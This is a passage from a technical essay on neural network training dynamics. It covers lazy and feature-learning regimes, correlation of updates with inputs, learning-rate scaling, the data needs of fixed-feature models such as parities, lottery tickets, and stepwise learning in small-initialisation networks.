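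*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* reports the correlation as an exponent, which is 0.5 if a layer's sums grow like √N and 1 if they grow like N. The measurements come from Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, trained for 50,000 steps. Under Adam, the exponent started at 0.5 in every layer and never exceeded 0.8 in the ordinary hidden layers. With 4,096 inputs, a sum with an exponent of 0.8 is about 12 times as large as a random sum (exponent 0.5) and about a fifth as large as a fully coherent one (exponent 1). In the readout layer, the exponent rose above 0.9 early in training under maximal-update scaling and then fell.

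These figures describe the whole weight matrix, including its random starting values, so they can hide a strong correlation in the updates. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured single updates separately. Their score is the length of ΔW z divided by the Frobenius norm of ΔW and the length of z. It is 1 if the update is fully correlated with the input, and about 1/√N if the two are unrelated. Dividing the update's score by the same score for the weights gives a ratio with a simple meaning:

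relative change in h = ratio × relative change in weights.

For the layer of 10,000 neurons, the ratio starts at 1/0.01 = 100, so a one per cent change in the weights can change the features by 100 per cent.

In language models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, this ratio soon fell to about 1, regardless of width. From then on, a one per cent change in the weights changed the layer's output by only about one per cent. The hidden-layer calculation therefore describes the early part of these runs well, but it describes single updates later in training much less well.

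Kosson and colleagues trace part of the fall to the size of the batch, the set of examples averaged in each step. For each example in a batch of B, its own term in the update produces a coherent sum proportional to N, the layer's number of inputs. Every other example produces a sum of about √N. If the examples are independent, these sums have random signs and together come to about √(BN), which exceeds the example's own sum once B is larger than N. Each batch contained 1,048,576 words or pieces of words, and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so independent examples would have outweighed an example's own term by at least about 13 to 1. At the start of training, the examples change the weights in similar directions and the correlation is high, but these changes become less similar as training goes on.

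In a small enough gradient step, no weight change raises the loss on the batch used to compute the step. The effects of the weight changes on that loss therefore don't cancel, even when the score is low and the change at any one input looks almost random.

The weights also become less correlated with their initial values during training. AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a constant learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1, the contribution of the initial weights would shrink to about 2 per cent of its original size after 10,000 steps. By then the matrix consists almost entirely of accumulated updates, so the assumption that the weights stay near their starting values no longer holds.

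Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, got a more favourable result. They also trained Transformers with AdamW, but they added up all the updates since the start of training and used the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm. The correlation often declined during training, but it hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

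The choice of norm can account for part of the disagreement. If an update stretches 100 perpendicular directions equally and the input lies along one of them, the score is 1 with the spectral norm but 0.1 with the Frobenius norm, which also counts the other 99 directions. Yang and colleagues computed gradient updates for small image networks with 300 neurons per layer and found that the effective number of directions an update acted on stayed below 10, even when the batch was large. How quickly the correlation declines therefore probably depends on how varied the data are, as well as on the batch size and the measure.

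In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) found partial correlation in Transformers that keep their weights and activations at fixed lengths. They assumed that a sum of n terms grows as n^0.75, halfway between the exponents for random terms (0.5) and coherent terms (1). A sum of 10,000 terms is then ten times as large as a random one. When they scaled learning rates using this exponent, the best setting for a narrow model was also the best for wider ones, and it carried over somewhat better than under maximal-update scaling.

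### What successful learning rates can tell us

Engineers use maximal-update scaling because it lets them tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Its derivation assumes that updates stay fully correlated with their inputs. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between maximal-update scaling and ordinary practice, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate of the embedding layer. That layer does not add up terms over the width, so the method's success is little evidence of coherent sums in the hidden layers.

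Better evidence comes from how the best learning rate changes with width. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, learning rates that assumed full correlation removed almost all of this dependence under Adam for three of the four scalings tested. Learning rates that assumed no correlation left a strong dependence in the same three, even though the measured correlation was only partial. This may be because the learning rate has to be safe when the correlation is strongest, even if only briefly. Consistent with this explanation, Kosson and colleagues found that maximal-update scaling helped mainly by keeping early steps small, and that a suitable gradual increase in the learning rate could sometimes replace it.

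### Ordinary networks with a single learning rate

Many networks use none of these special scalings. Their weights start at a size of one over the square root of the number of inputs, and all layers share one learning rate. Infinite-width theory seems to imply that such networks must be lazy to remain stable.

In a network with N = 10,000, the readout weights and the backward signals both start at about 0.01. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.0001, a hidden weight changes by 0.000001, h_i by 0.01 and the output by about 1, so training is lazy. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 makes these changes 100 times larger, at 0.0001, 1 and 100 respectively. With the squared loss, an output that overshoots by 100 makes the next gradient about a hundred times larger, and training diverges.

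The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each output never exceeds 1 in size, however large the output becomes. Haas and colleagues prove that this lets the hidden layers learn features at the higher learning rate without training becoming unstable, even though the outputs grow with width. In their experiments, the best learning rates fell much more slowly with width N than the 1/N predicted by theory, often at about 1/√N, the scaling at which hidden features keep changing as width grows.

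An ordinary classifier of this kind can therefore be in the rich regime after its hidden weights have moved by only one per cent, so small weight changes alone do not show that training was lazy. Determining whether it was requires comparing the activations, or the tangent kernel, on the same inputs before and after training.

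## What a sum of many fixed features can learn from limited data

A lazy network fits its training examples by reweighting features it had before training on any labels. Under the overlap-squared rule, features that closely match the labels each gain the most influence, but a very large number of features that match slightly by accident also gain some. How well the network does on new inputs depends on which group of features contributed more to the fit.

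### Perfect and random features

We can also use the toy network of perfect and random features, introduced earlier for a single training step, to study what happens when training reaches an exact fit. It has N fixed features and n training inputs with labels y of +1 or −1. A share p of the features match every label. The rest are +1 or −1 by coin toss.

If the readout weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each step changes the weight w_i of feature i by a combination of that feature's values on the training inputs, so the final weight has the form

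w_i = Σ_j c_j f_i(x_j),

with one coefficient c_j for each example. The output at training input x_k is then Σ_j c_j K(x_j, x_k), where K(x_j, x_k) is the sum of f_i(x_j) f_i(x_k) over all features. When j and k are the same, every feature adds 1 and K is N. When they differ, the perfect features add pN y_j y_k, and the random features cancel if the network is wide enough.

Now try coefficients proportional to the labels, c_j = c y_j. The output at x_k becomes

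c N (pn + 1 − p) y_k,

which equals the label if c = 1/(N(pn + 1 − p)). The term pn comes from the perfect features and 1 − p from the random ones, so the two groups contribute to the fit in the ratio

pn to 1 − p.

With 1,000 examples and p = 0.0001, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.9999, and the perfect features supply about 9 per cent of the fit. With p = 0.01, the ratio is 10 to 0.99, and they supply about 91 per cent. In both cases a perfect feature gets about 32 times the weight of a typical random one, but when p = 0.0001 there are 9,999 random features for each perfect one, so the random features together supply most of the fit.

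### What happens on a new input

Suppose the perfect features also give the correct label on a new input, while the value of each random feature is a new coin toss. The new tosses are independent of the weights, so the random features' contributions cancel in an infinitely wide network. The output is 0.09 times the correct label in the first case, for a squared error of about 0.83, and 0.91 times the correct label in the second, for a squared error of about 0.008.

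If only the sign of the output counts, however, the infinitely wide network is right both times, though a finite one may be wrong. With 10,000 features and p = 0.0001, a single perfect feature adds 0.09 to the output, while the random features add noise of about 0.3, so the sign is right only about six times in ten. With a million features, the noise falls to about 0.03 and the sign is almost always right.

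So the toy model shows only that the correct answer is diluted, which is less serious than a wrong answer. Real random neurons do more harm than coin tosses because they are smooth functions of the input. A neuron that happens to match the labels will respond similarly to nearby new inputs, and many such neurons can be wrong in the same way. An experiment by the toy model's creator, with small networks trained on four points in a plane, showed something similar. Narrow networks filled in the rest of the plane differently from run to run, often with jagged boundaries, while wide ones converged on the same smooth function each time.

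### Where the exponential data requirement comes from

The perfect features supply more than half of the fit once pn exceeds 1 − p. If we define a feature's complexity C by p = 2^−C, so that each extra unit of complexity makes the feature half as common, this takes about 2^C examples.

An ideal method would need far fewer examples. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction, considers every possible computer program, gives shorter programs more weight and discards any that conflict with the data. If we treated the toy model's features the same way, a random feature would match all n labels with probability 2^−n, and the perfect features would outnumber the remaining random ones after about C examples. Regression keeps every feature and only shrinks the random features' influence relative to that of the perfect ones, in proportion to 1/n.

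| Complexity C | Share of perfect features | Examples needed by selection | Examples needed by regression on fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | about 20 | about a million |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | about 40 | about a trillion |

### Which assumptions the result depends on

This argument depends on training finding the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose it minimised the sum of absolute weights instead. Let w_i be feature i's weight and o_i its overlap with the labels, which lies between −1 and 1. In any exact fit, the sum of w_i o_i must be 1, so the absolute weights must add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if all the weight is on features that match every label, or every label reversed. Random features rarely do, so the perfect features would dominate after about C examples, as in selection.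 Woodworth and colleagues' model moves toward this kind of solution when its weights start small, which is one way that rich training can reduce the data needed.

Starting from random readout weights changes the result less. Gradient descent doesn't change any combination of weights that has no effect on the training outputs, so the learned function keeps a random part of the initial function. This part adds noise on new inputs without helping the perfect features.

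The model also assumes that only the readout weights learn, because gradients in the earlier layers become infinitely smaller as the width grows. With ordinary starting weights and a single learning rate, this assumption is right for one hidden layer but wrong for deeper networks. A weight between two hidden layers has a gradient about √N times smaller than a readout weight's, but there are N times as many of these weights. Their squared gradients therefore add up to a similar total, so the two layers contribute similar amounts to the tangent kernel. Adding the gradients of hidden weights to the set of features corrects the model. These gradients are also fixed before training in a lazy network, so the calculation still applies, but p is now the share of the kernel that comes from perfect features.

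The weakest assumption is p = 2^−C, because it is a definition. It automatically makes the data requirement exponential in C, without establishing how common useful features are in a real network. In the discussion under *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features*, a 2021 post, its author distinguishes the claim that every function produced by a large share of random weights is simple from the converse, that every simple function is produced by a large share of random weights. Mathematical results support the first claim, but learning from few examples requires the second, which could fail even for very simple functions.

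A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argues that, for neural networks, a function's simplicity should be measured by the size of the circuit that computes it rather than the length of the shortest program that does. The commenter also doubts that simpler functions get more weight under the scaling that produces fixed features.

### Parities: a case with no assumption about rarity

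We can prove, without assuming anything about p, that fixed features need a huge number of examples to learn some targets. Let each input be a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. A parity is the product of the numbers at a fixed set of positions, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. With d = 30, there are M = 155,117,520 parities that use exactly 15 positions. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their overlap is zero.

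A lazy network that starts with zero output learns a function of the form Σ_j c_j K(x, x_j), with one term for each of the n training examples. The starting weights and training inputs determine the functions K(x, x_j), and the labels affect only the coefficients c_j. Combinations of n functions span at most n dimensions. Because the M parities are mutually perpendicular, the fractions of them that lie within those dimensions add up to at most n, so the average fraction is at most n/M. Raising that average to one half takes at least 78 million examples, however wide the network is.

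Selecting the right parity takes about 40 random examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities, so after 40 the chance that any wrong one still fits all of them is about 1 in 7,000. The target isn't hard to compute either, since a network with a few dozen hidden neurons can count the −1s and flip its output each time the count goes up by one.

The same bound requires fewer examples for patterns that involve few inputs. There are 435 parities of two positions among 30, so the bound requires only 218 examples to capture half of an average one. Fixed features can therefore do well on targets made of such patterns and still fail on a target that combines many inputs.

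### Lottery tickets in the tangent space

The idea that training selects something already present also has a well-known version without kernels. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) showed that trained networks contain sparse subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, that can learn the task on their own if their weights are reset to their initial values. In a popular retelling, the random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training strengthens it while weakening the others.

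The experiments do not establish that training seeks out a well-initialised subnetwork. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, point out that Frankle and Carbin offered this idea only as an untested conjecture. Martinelli and colleagues tested whether having a winning ticket is enough. They took networks of four hidden neurons whose starting weights had led them to match a four-neuron target network, added one randomly initialised neuron, and trained again. Only about 65 per cent of the runs succeeded. The rest of the network can spoil a winning ticket, so a wide network is not simply running many independent attempts in parallel.

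Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed a version of the hypothesis without subnetworks. He doubted that a random network contains anything that recognises dogs. He suggested that the tickets are all the functions the linearised network can reach, one for each possible list of weight changes. He calls this set the parameter tangent space.

In a lazy network, the starting weights determine the whole set of candidate functions before training uses any labels, and the labels only determine which one training selects. With more weights than examples, the set will usually contain many functions that fit the data exactly. The proposal therefore explains how a lazy network can learn while its weights barely move, without requiring a lucky subnetwork.

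Wentworth's claim that training in effect picks at random among the tickets that fit the data is less convincing. In the linearised network, gradient descent with the squared loss picks the fit closest to the starting weights, so the only randomness is in those weights. This choice matters a lot in the toy model, where putting all the weight on perfect features fits the training data exactly, but so does spreading most of it over random ones.

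### Does the detector have to be there at the start?

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that the tangent-space proposal implies that untrained networks contain dog detectors, which Wentworth had doubted. Training does produce networks that recognise dogs, and if it stays in the tangent space, it can do so only if some combination of neurons in a layer detects dogs before training.

Two replies corrected the premise. One said the relevant functions are the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, not just the activations. The other added that the combination runs over all the weights in the network, not just those in one layer. Both are right, but they only add places where the detector could be. If a lazy network learns to detect dogs, then some combination of its initial gradients detects dogs.

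A wide enough set of random functions can be combined into almost anything, so that conclusion is less surprising than it sounds. In the parity example, a suitable network with fixed features can combine them to compute any of the 155 million parities, but it needs at least 78 million examples to find even half of a typical one. "Already there" can therefore mean that one neuron responds to dogs, or that a combination of millions of weak features would do so if somebody knew the coefficients. Wentworth denied the first, and the commenter's argument establishes only the second. A commenter in the discussion *NTK doesn't learn features* also distinguishes being able to fit any function from learning it from little data, and suggests that a proper test should let the number of inputs grow with the number of examples.

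Pruning adds a third sense. Removing connections from a random network can leave a circuit that detects dogs, but doing so changes what the remaining neurons compute. Wentworth gives the example of a network with many connections of different strengths between every pair of neurons. We could make any circuit of that size by deleting the right connections, so most of the information about dogs would come from choosing which ones to delete.

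*NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* responded to this line of thought by arguing that a lazy network's neurons hardly change, so it could only have a neuron that detects cars if it started with one. That is extremely unlikely for any complex feature. Wentworth objected in the comments that some combinations of activations could still change substantially. The author agreed that a few do, such as combinations weighted by the output's derivatives, but expected nearly all others to stay the same.

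The post's more telling point is about transfer, where a network trained on one task learns a related task from fewer examples. Training a lazy network on the first task leaves its tangent kernel unchanged, so it carries over only its current output. Suppose both tasks depend on detecting eyes, but the second target is the negative of the first. A lazy network starts the second task with its output at −1 times the target, which doubles the initial error. A network that had developed an eye detector could adapt by reversing one readout weight. Wentworth replied that the starting point can still influence which solution training finds, and that kernel models had matched ordinary networks on many tasks. The author answered that those tasks were fairly simple.

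### When the neurons can adapt to the labels

Under mean-field scaling, where the output scale α is 1, the population of neurons changes in response to the labels. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) determines what such a network can learn from a reasonable amount of data, even at infinite width.

Their learner is Bayesian. It starts from a prior in which the weights are independent and each follows a bell curve. It then multiplies the probability of each possible network by a factor proportional to exp(−N β L), where L is the training loss and β sets how strongly the loss counts, so networks that fit the training examples better become more likely. The learned network is a random draw from the reweighted distribution, so the learner doesn't use gradient descent.

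One measure of how hard a target is is the probability that the prior produces a network with a small error on it. This probability falls with the network's width N roughly as e^(−Ns), where s is called the reduced entropy. If a tenth of all random neurons were suitable and every neuron in the network had to be suitable, the probability would be 0.1^N and s would be about 2.3. A target with a small s requires little from each neuron, however many neurons there are.

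The theorem concerns families of targets with one member for each number of inputs d, where each input is +1 or −1 and all combinations are equally likely. "Polynomial" means no larger than some fixed power of d. With d = 30, d³ is 27,000, while 2^d is over a billion. For networks of a fixed depth, these statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide learner reaches a small error on new inputs from polynomially many examples.
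- A learner of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to within a small error.
- The reduced entropy of the target is at most polynomial in d.

Parities satisfy the third statement, so the infinitely wide mean-field learner can learn them from polynomially many examples. Vaintrob and Hänni contrast this with the standard scaling, under which the infinitely wide network becomes a fixed kernel method and provably needs more than polynomially many examples. The equivalence also implies that if no network of polynomial width can compute a target, even infinitely many neurons cannot learn it from polynomially many examples.

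### Cloning and sampling neurons

Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small network implies a small reduced entropy by copying it into a wide one. If the small network has W neurons per hidden layer, they divide the N neurons in each wide layer into W equal groups, and each neuron in a group approximately copies the same original neuron. The average over N contributions then equals the original average over W, so the output is nearly the same.

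For each copied neuron, only about d + W + 1 quantities must be close to particular values, and the rest can stay random. With d = 30, W = 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, each copied neuron adds about 81 × ln 100 ≈ 373 to the bound on the reduced entropy, plus an amount that depends on the size of the original weights. This bound does not depend on N, so the reduced entropy stays bounded as the network widens.

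Conversely, one can sample a small network from an infinite one. With one hidden layer, the infinite network's output is an average over its population of neurons. If every term lies between −1 and 1, the average over a random sample of 6,000 neurons will be within 0.1 of that output at any one input, except with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Across all the billion possible inputs with d = 30, the chance of a larger error anywhere is about 1 in 5,000. The required sample grows in proportion to d, although the number of inputs doubles each time d increases by 1.

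Deeper networks are harder to analyse because each neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer below. Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's patterns over inputs by their eigenvalues in the kernel formed by that layer's activations. These eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 patterns can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or above. The proof keeps the neurons' learned behaviour along these few strong patterns, called active, and replaces it with fresh random noise from the prior along the many weak ones, called lazy. They prove that this hardly changes the output at any input, because the data have little influence on the weak patterns. The same layer can therefore contain some directions shaped by the labels and others that are still essentially random.

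Sampling also explains why the infinite network generalises. Polynomially many examples are enough to make the training error close to the true error simultaneously for all networks of a given polynomial size. The function the infinite network learns is close to one of these networks at every input, so its low training error implies low error on new inputs too.

The cloned network shows that many small contributions need not come from many weak features. With a million neurons in 50 groups of 20,000 near-copies, each neuron supplies about a millionth of the average, but there are only 50 different features. In a lazy network of the same width, the contributions can change by equally small amounts, but they come from a million different features that were never adapted to the target. The two networks can need very different amounts of data.

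### How far the theorem reaches

Vaintrob and Hänni require a bounded activation function. This excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows sigmoids, which level off at both ends. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of +1 and −1, unlike images or text. Their theorem compares infinite width with polynomial width, and they leave the widths in between to later work.

Depth is a more serious limitation, because the bounds are polynomial for each fixed depth but the exponent grows with the number of layers. If a bound were d^L for d inputs and L layers, with 100 inputs it would be 10,000 for two layers and 10²⁰ for ten. The results for deep networks therefore show what is possible in principle, but give no usable estimate of how many examples or neurons a real network needs. The constructions also do not preserve depth, so Vaintrob and Hänni decline to state their result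 as a formal equivalence with small circuits.

They also don't claim that gradient descent finds the networks that their Bayesian learner would. It might not when the target is a parity. At the start of training, a neuron's overlap with a typical parity of 15 out of 30 positions is at most about 1/√M, or 0.00008. An overlap estimated from a million examples has a random error of about 0.001, twelve times as large, so the first gradient step is mostly noise. The Bayesian learner avoids this problem because it compares complete networks by how well they fit the data and doesn't need to follow a gradient to a good one.

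Gradient descent is more likely to succeed on targets that it can learn in stages, such as the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. Neurons that have learned to respond to x₁ can more easily learn x₁x₂, and so on. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (Göring, London and colleagues) cites staircase functions as a case where networks can outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude. It also warns that existing theories mostly measure how strongly features change rather than how useful the new features are.

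Fixed features may not explain every poor result of an infinite-width model. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the performance gap with finite networks to deriving those models from plain stochastic gradient descent, and reports that a new limit based on Adam-like training closed the gap in experiments.

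## Recognising when a few parts do most of the work

The output of a network with 10,000 neurons can rise by 1 because every neuron's contribution rises by 0.0001, or because ten contributions rise by 0.1 each while the other 9,990 hardly change. An account based on many small changes fails mainly in the second case, which is common when the weights start out very small. The loss then often falls in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

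A few parts come to dominate because each part grows in proportion to its current size. This happens when a part is the product of two weights that both start near zero, since each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. A part that starts slightly larger or grows slightly faster can then end up far ahead of the rest. With fixed features, a gradient step instead adds an amount to each contribution that does not depend on the contribution's current size.

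### Fitting a matrix with two vectors

The simplest example has no neurons. Take a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is p_i q_j, the product of one number from a list p and one from a list q. Such a table is an outer product. The rank of any table is the number of outer products needed to build it, so this one has rank 1. The model is another outer product, with entries u_i v_j, and gradient descent adjusts u and v to reduce

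L = ½ Σ (p_i q_j − u_i v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all entries. Taking derivatives gives

du/dt = (q·v) p − |v|² u and dv/dt = (p·u) q − |u|² v.

Choose units in which p and q have length 1. We can then split u into a right part, x p, and a wrong part perpendicular to p, and split v into y q and a wrong part perpendicular to q. The equations for u become

dx/dt = y − |v|² x, and d(wrong part)/dt = −|v|² (wrong part).

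The wrong part only shrinks, because anything in the output that is missing from the target adds to the squared error. The right part, x, shrinks at the same relative rate, but its update also includes the term y, the right part of the other vector. The update to y includes x, so the two right parts reinforce each other.

This reinforcement is weak at the start. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.1 along any given direction, so the wrong part makes up 99 per cent of its squared length. If u and v start with equal right parts and with wrong parts of equal length, the ratio of the right part's length to the wrong part's length grows exactly as e^t. The equations then have a closed-form solution, which gives the following losses.

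| Time | Loss, 100 dimensions | Loss, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A model whose output is zero everywhere has a loss of 0.5. The loss first falls toward this value as the wrong parts decay, then plateaus near it until the right parts have grown enough to lower it further. The plateau is barely visible in 100 dimensions and clear in 10,000, where the right parts start ten times smaller. If x and y start with opposite signs, the smaller one must first change sign, as in the exact solution for anti-aligned neurons, and the plateau lasts longer.

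The plateau appears because neither vector has a strong gradient until the other is partly right. If only u had to be learned, with v fixed at q, its equation would be du/dt = p − u, and the error would decay exponentially from the start, with no plateau.

### From one outer product to a hundred

A target of rank k is a sum of k outer products, and the model is a sum of k outer products too. If the vectors are the columns of matrices P and Q for the target and U and V for the model, then

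dU/dt = P (QᵀV) − U (VᵀV).

As before, the first term adds the right directions in proportion to how much V already overlaps with Q, and the second shrinks U.

In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, the loss at rank 1 fell, levelled off and then dropped again. The loss curve at rank 10 was similar but had a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, there was no plateau. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, in a decline that resembled a power law.

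Two things change at full rank. The 100 starting vectors span the whole space, so every target vector is some combination of them and the gradient toward the target is strong from the beginning. The model also learns different parts of the target at different speeds, which spreads the drop over a longer time. The first effect should make the plateau shorter at rank 10 than at rank 1, because k random vectors span a space that contains, on average, k per cent of a target vector's squared length. The simulations showed a longer plateau at rank 10, so the first effect explains the full-rank case better than the ranks in between.

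At full rank, the learned vectors were not parallel to the target vectors. Many different sets of 100 outer products add up to the same matrix, and training only has to find one of them.

The plateau also depends on the optimiser. When Adam replaced plain gradient descent, the plateau at rank 100 came back in every example. During it, two learned vectors often moved toward the same target vector before one of them turned toward another. Adam may make such collisions more common by making different vectors move at more similar speeds, but this is a guess. All of these simulations were limited to a few runs from different random starts, with no systematic count of how often each pattern occurred.

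### Singular modes that appear one at a time

In a deep linear network, the strength of a mode is the product ab of its connections into and out of the hidden layer. If a and b start equal, the law given earlier becomes

d(ab)/dt = 2η ab (s − ab),

where s is the mode's strength in the data. Saxe and colleagues solve this equation. With u₀ as the starting value of ab,

ab = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2sηt)).

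This curve is S-shaped and reaches half its final height at about ηt = ln(s/u₀)/(2s). Stronger modes therefore appear earlier, and a smaller starting value u₀ delays all of them. The table applies the formula to three modes that start at one millionth.

| Mode strength s | Time to half height | Time from 10% to 90% | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
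| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0 |

The loss starts at 10.5 and falls in three steps. Each mode stays close to zero for most of the time it takes to learn, then rises quickly. With a fixed tangent kernel, the error in each mode would start to decay at once.

When the starting weights are not aligned with the modes, the equations contain another term that pushes modes away from sharing combinations of hidden neurons, until each mode has its own combination, perpendicular to the others. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations from small random weights, this competition between modes made learning happen somewhat later than the formula predicts.

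A rotation of the hidden layer can spread such a mode over 10,000 neurons without changing the output. Each neuron's share of the change is then tiny, but the mode's contribution has still grown by a factor of a million, so an approximation that freezes the features at their starting values would fail completely.

### Directions change before the loss does

A network's features can change during a plateau in the loss. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analyse a linear network whose output weights start at zero and whose input weights start in random directions at a small size set by a number ρ. At times of order one, the directions of the network's modes turn toward those of the data, while the modes' strengths and the loss stay at their starting values. They call this silent alignment, a name they credit to Atanasov and colleagues.

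The calculation behind it is short. While the weights are tiny, a mode of strength σ grows from about ρ in proportion to e^(2σt), so it reaches order one at about

t = ln(1/ρ)/(2σ).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸, modes of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 appear at times of about 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. The directions of two modes with different strengths separate much sooner. Even while both modes are negligible, the stronger one outgrows the weaker by a factor of e^(2 × gap × t), where the gap is the difference between their strengths. For strengths 2 and 1, this factor is about 50 at time 2. By the time the first mode affects the loss, its direction is almost exactly right.

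By contrast, two modes with nearly equal strengths of 1 and 0.99 appear together as a mixture at this starting size. The stronger one has grown only about 20 per cent larger than the weaker by the time both become visible.

During silent alignment, all the features change direction while the weights and loss barely change, so neither is a reliable sign that the features are fixed. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, each column of input weights starts with a length of about 0.00014, and a change of similar size is enough to turn it to a new direction. That change is negligible next to the final weights and has no visible effect on the loss.

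Martin and colleagues also let the input, hidden and output dimensions grow together, which increases the number of modes. With only a few modes, the loss falls in steps. Their plots for 24 and 96 dimensions show the steps becoming smaller and more numerous, and in the limit they merge into a continuous front. At time t = c ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2c), provided the hidden layer is wide enough to hold them, and almost nothing of the weaker ones, which account for all the remaining loss. The loss can fall smoothly even though every mode is either almost absent or almost fully learned.

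The exact solution requires whitened inputs and this starting arrangement. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to still occur without whitening, because the terms that contain the input correlations are negligible while the weights are small. They analyse the fit to the training data, not generalisation.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin and colleagues extend the stepwise picture to networks with nonlinear neurons. Their method, called alternating gradient flows, approximates how a two-layer network trains when its weights start very small. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones, which produce nearly all of the output.

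A dormant neuron has almost no effect on the remaining error r(x), so r(x) stays nearly constant while the active neurons are settled. A dormant neuron's utility is the average over the data of its contribution times r(x). This is the same kind of overlap that determines the gradient's direction when features are fixed, except that r(x) excludes what the active neurons have already learned. Gradient descent turns each dormant neuron toward higher utility and lengthens it at a rate that depends on its utility in its current direction.

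The turning finishes first. A neuron whose weight vector has length 0.001 must grow a thousandfold before it matters, but its direction only has to turn through an ordinary angle. The method therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron increases its utility independently of the others, until one of them reaches a length of about 1 and becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This gives a new remaining error, and hence new utilities for the neurons that are still dormant.

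The first step explains why most neurons can stay idle. Suppose two neurons start with the same small length and settle in directions with utilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If a contribution is the product of one hidden and one readout weight, length grows exponentially at a rate proportional to utility. When the first neuron reaches length 1, the second's contribution is about 6 per cent of the first's if both started at length 0.001, and about 0.4 per cent if both started at a millionth. If both were useful for the same pattern, the first neuron now removes that pattern from the error, and with it the signal that was making the second grow.

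The wait is much longer when a contribution is a product of more weights. A neuron with a starting length of 0.01 has to accumulate, over time, a utility of 4.6 in suitable units for products of two weights, 99 for products of three and about 5,000 for products of four. Attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a Transformer, can behave like products of three weights in a simplified linear version. Kunin and colleagues recover an earlier result that such heads learn the main directions of variation in their inputs one after another, with a plateau before each.

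One new example is a network with squared activations that adds whole numbers modulo 20. Each number is encoded as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. According to the formula for the loss, the first step removes 76 per cent of the initial loss, the second 19 per cent and the third 5 per cent. Halving a wave's amplitude makes the estimated wait before the network learns it eight times longer, if the dormant neurons start at the same length. Six neurons are enough to represent one wave exactly, so each step adds a small group of neurons rather than a single one.

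Kunin and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights approach zero, training follows the alternating steps exactly in diagonal linear networks, which have one product of weights per input, like the model by Woodworth and colleagues. For ordinary linear networks, they offer a conjecture supported by simulations. For modular addition, they prove what happens in each step under simplifying assumptions and check the whole sequence numerically. An active neuron can become dormant again, and in diagonal networks it must do so before its coefficient can change sign.

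### How many neurons specialise

The theories above start from very small weights, but a few neurons can also dominate in networks whose weights start at an ordinary size and that train for a long time with weight decay and added noise. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons this way. Each of its 35 inputs was +1 or −1, and the target was the product of four of them. With too few examples, no neuron overlapped noticeably with the target. Past a critical number of examples, nine neurons developed a strong overlap, with much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. Most of the other neurons stayed near their starting state.

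They explain this as self-reinforcing input feature selection. A neuron with slightly larger weights on the relevant inputs gets a more useful gradient, which increases those weights further. As it improves the output, the remaining error shrinks for every neuron, and weight decay outweighs the gradient in those that have learned more slowly.

Their first theory left this out. It replaced the influence of all other neurons on a given neuron with an average, and so treated every neuron as drawn from the same distribution. Physicists call this a mean-field theory (the name here does not refer to the mean-field scaling of the output). The theory predicted roughly when learning would begin, but it greatly underestimated how much the network improved afterwards because it described a typical neuron, and the nine neurons that mattered were not typical.

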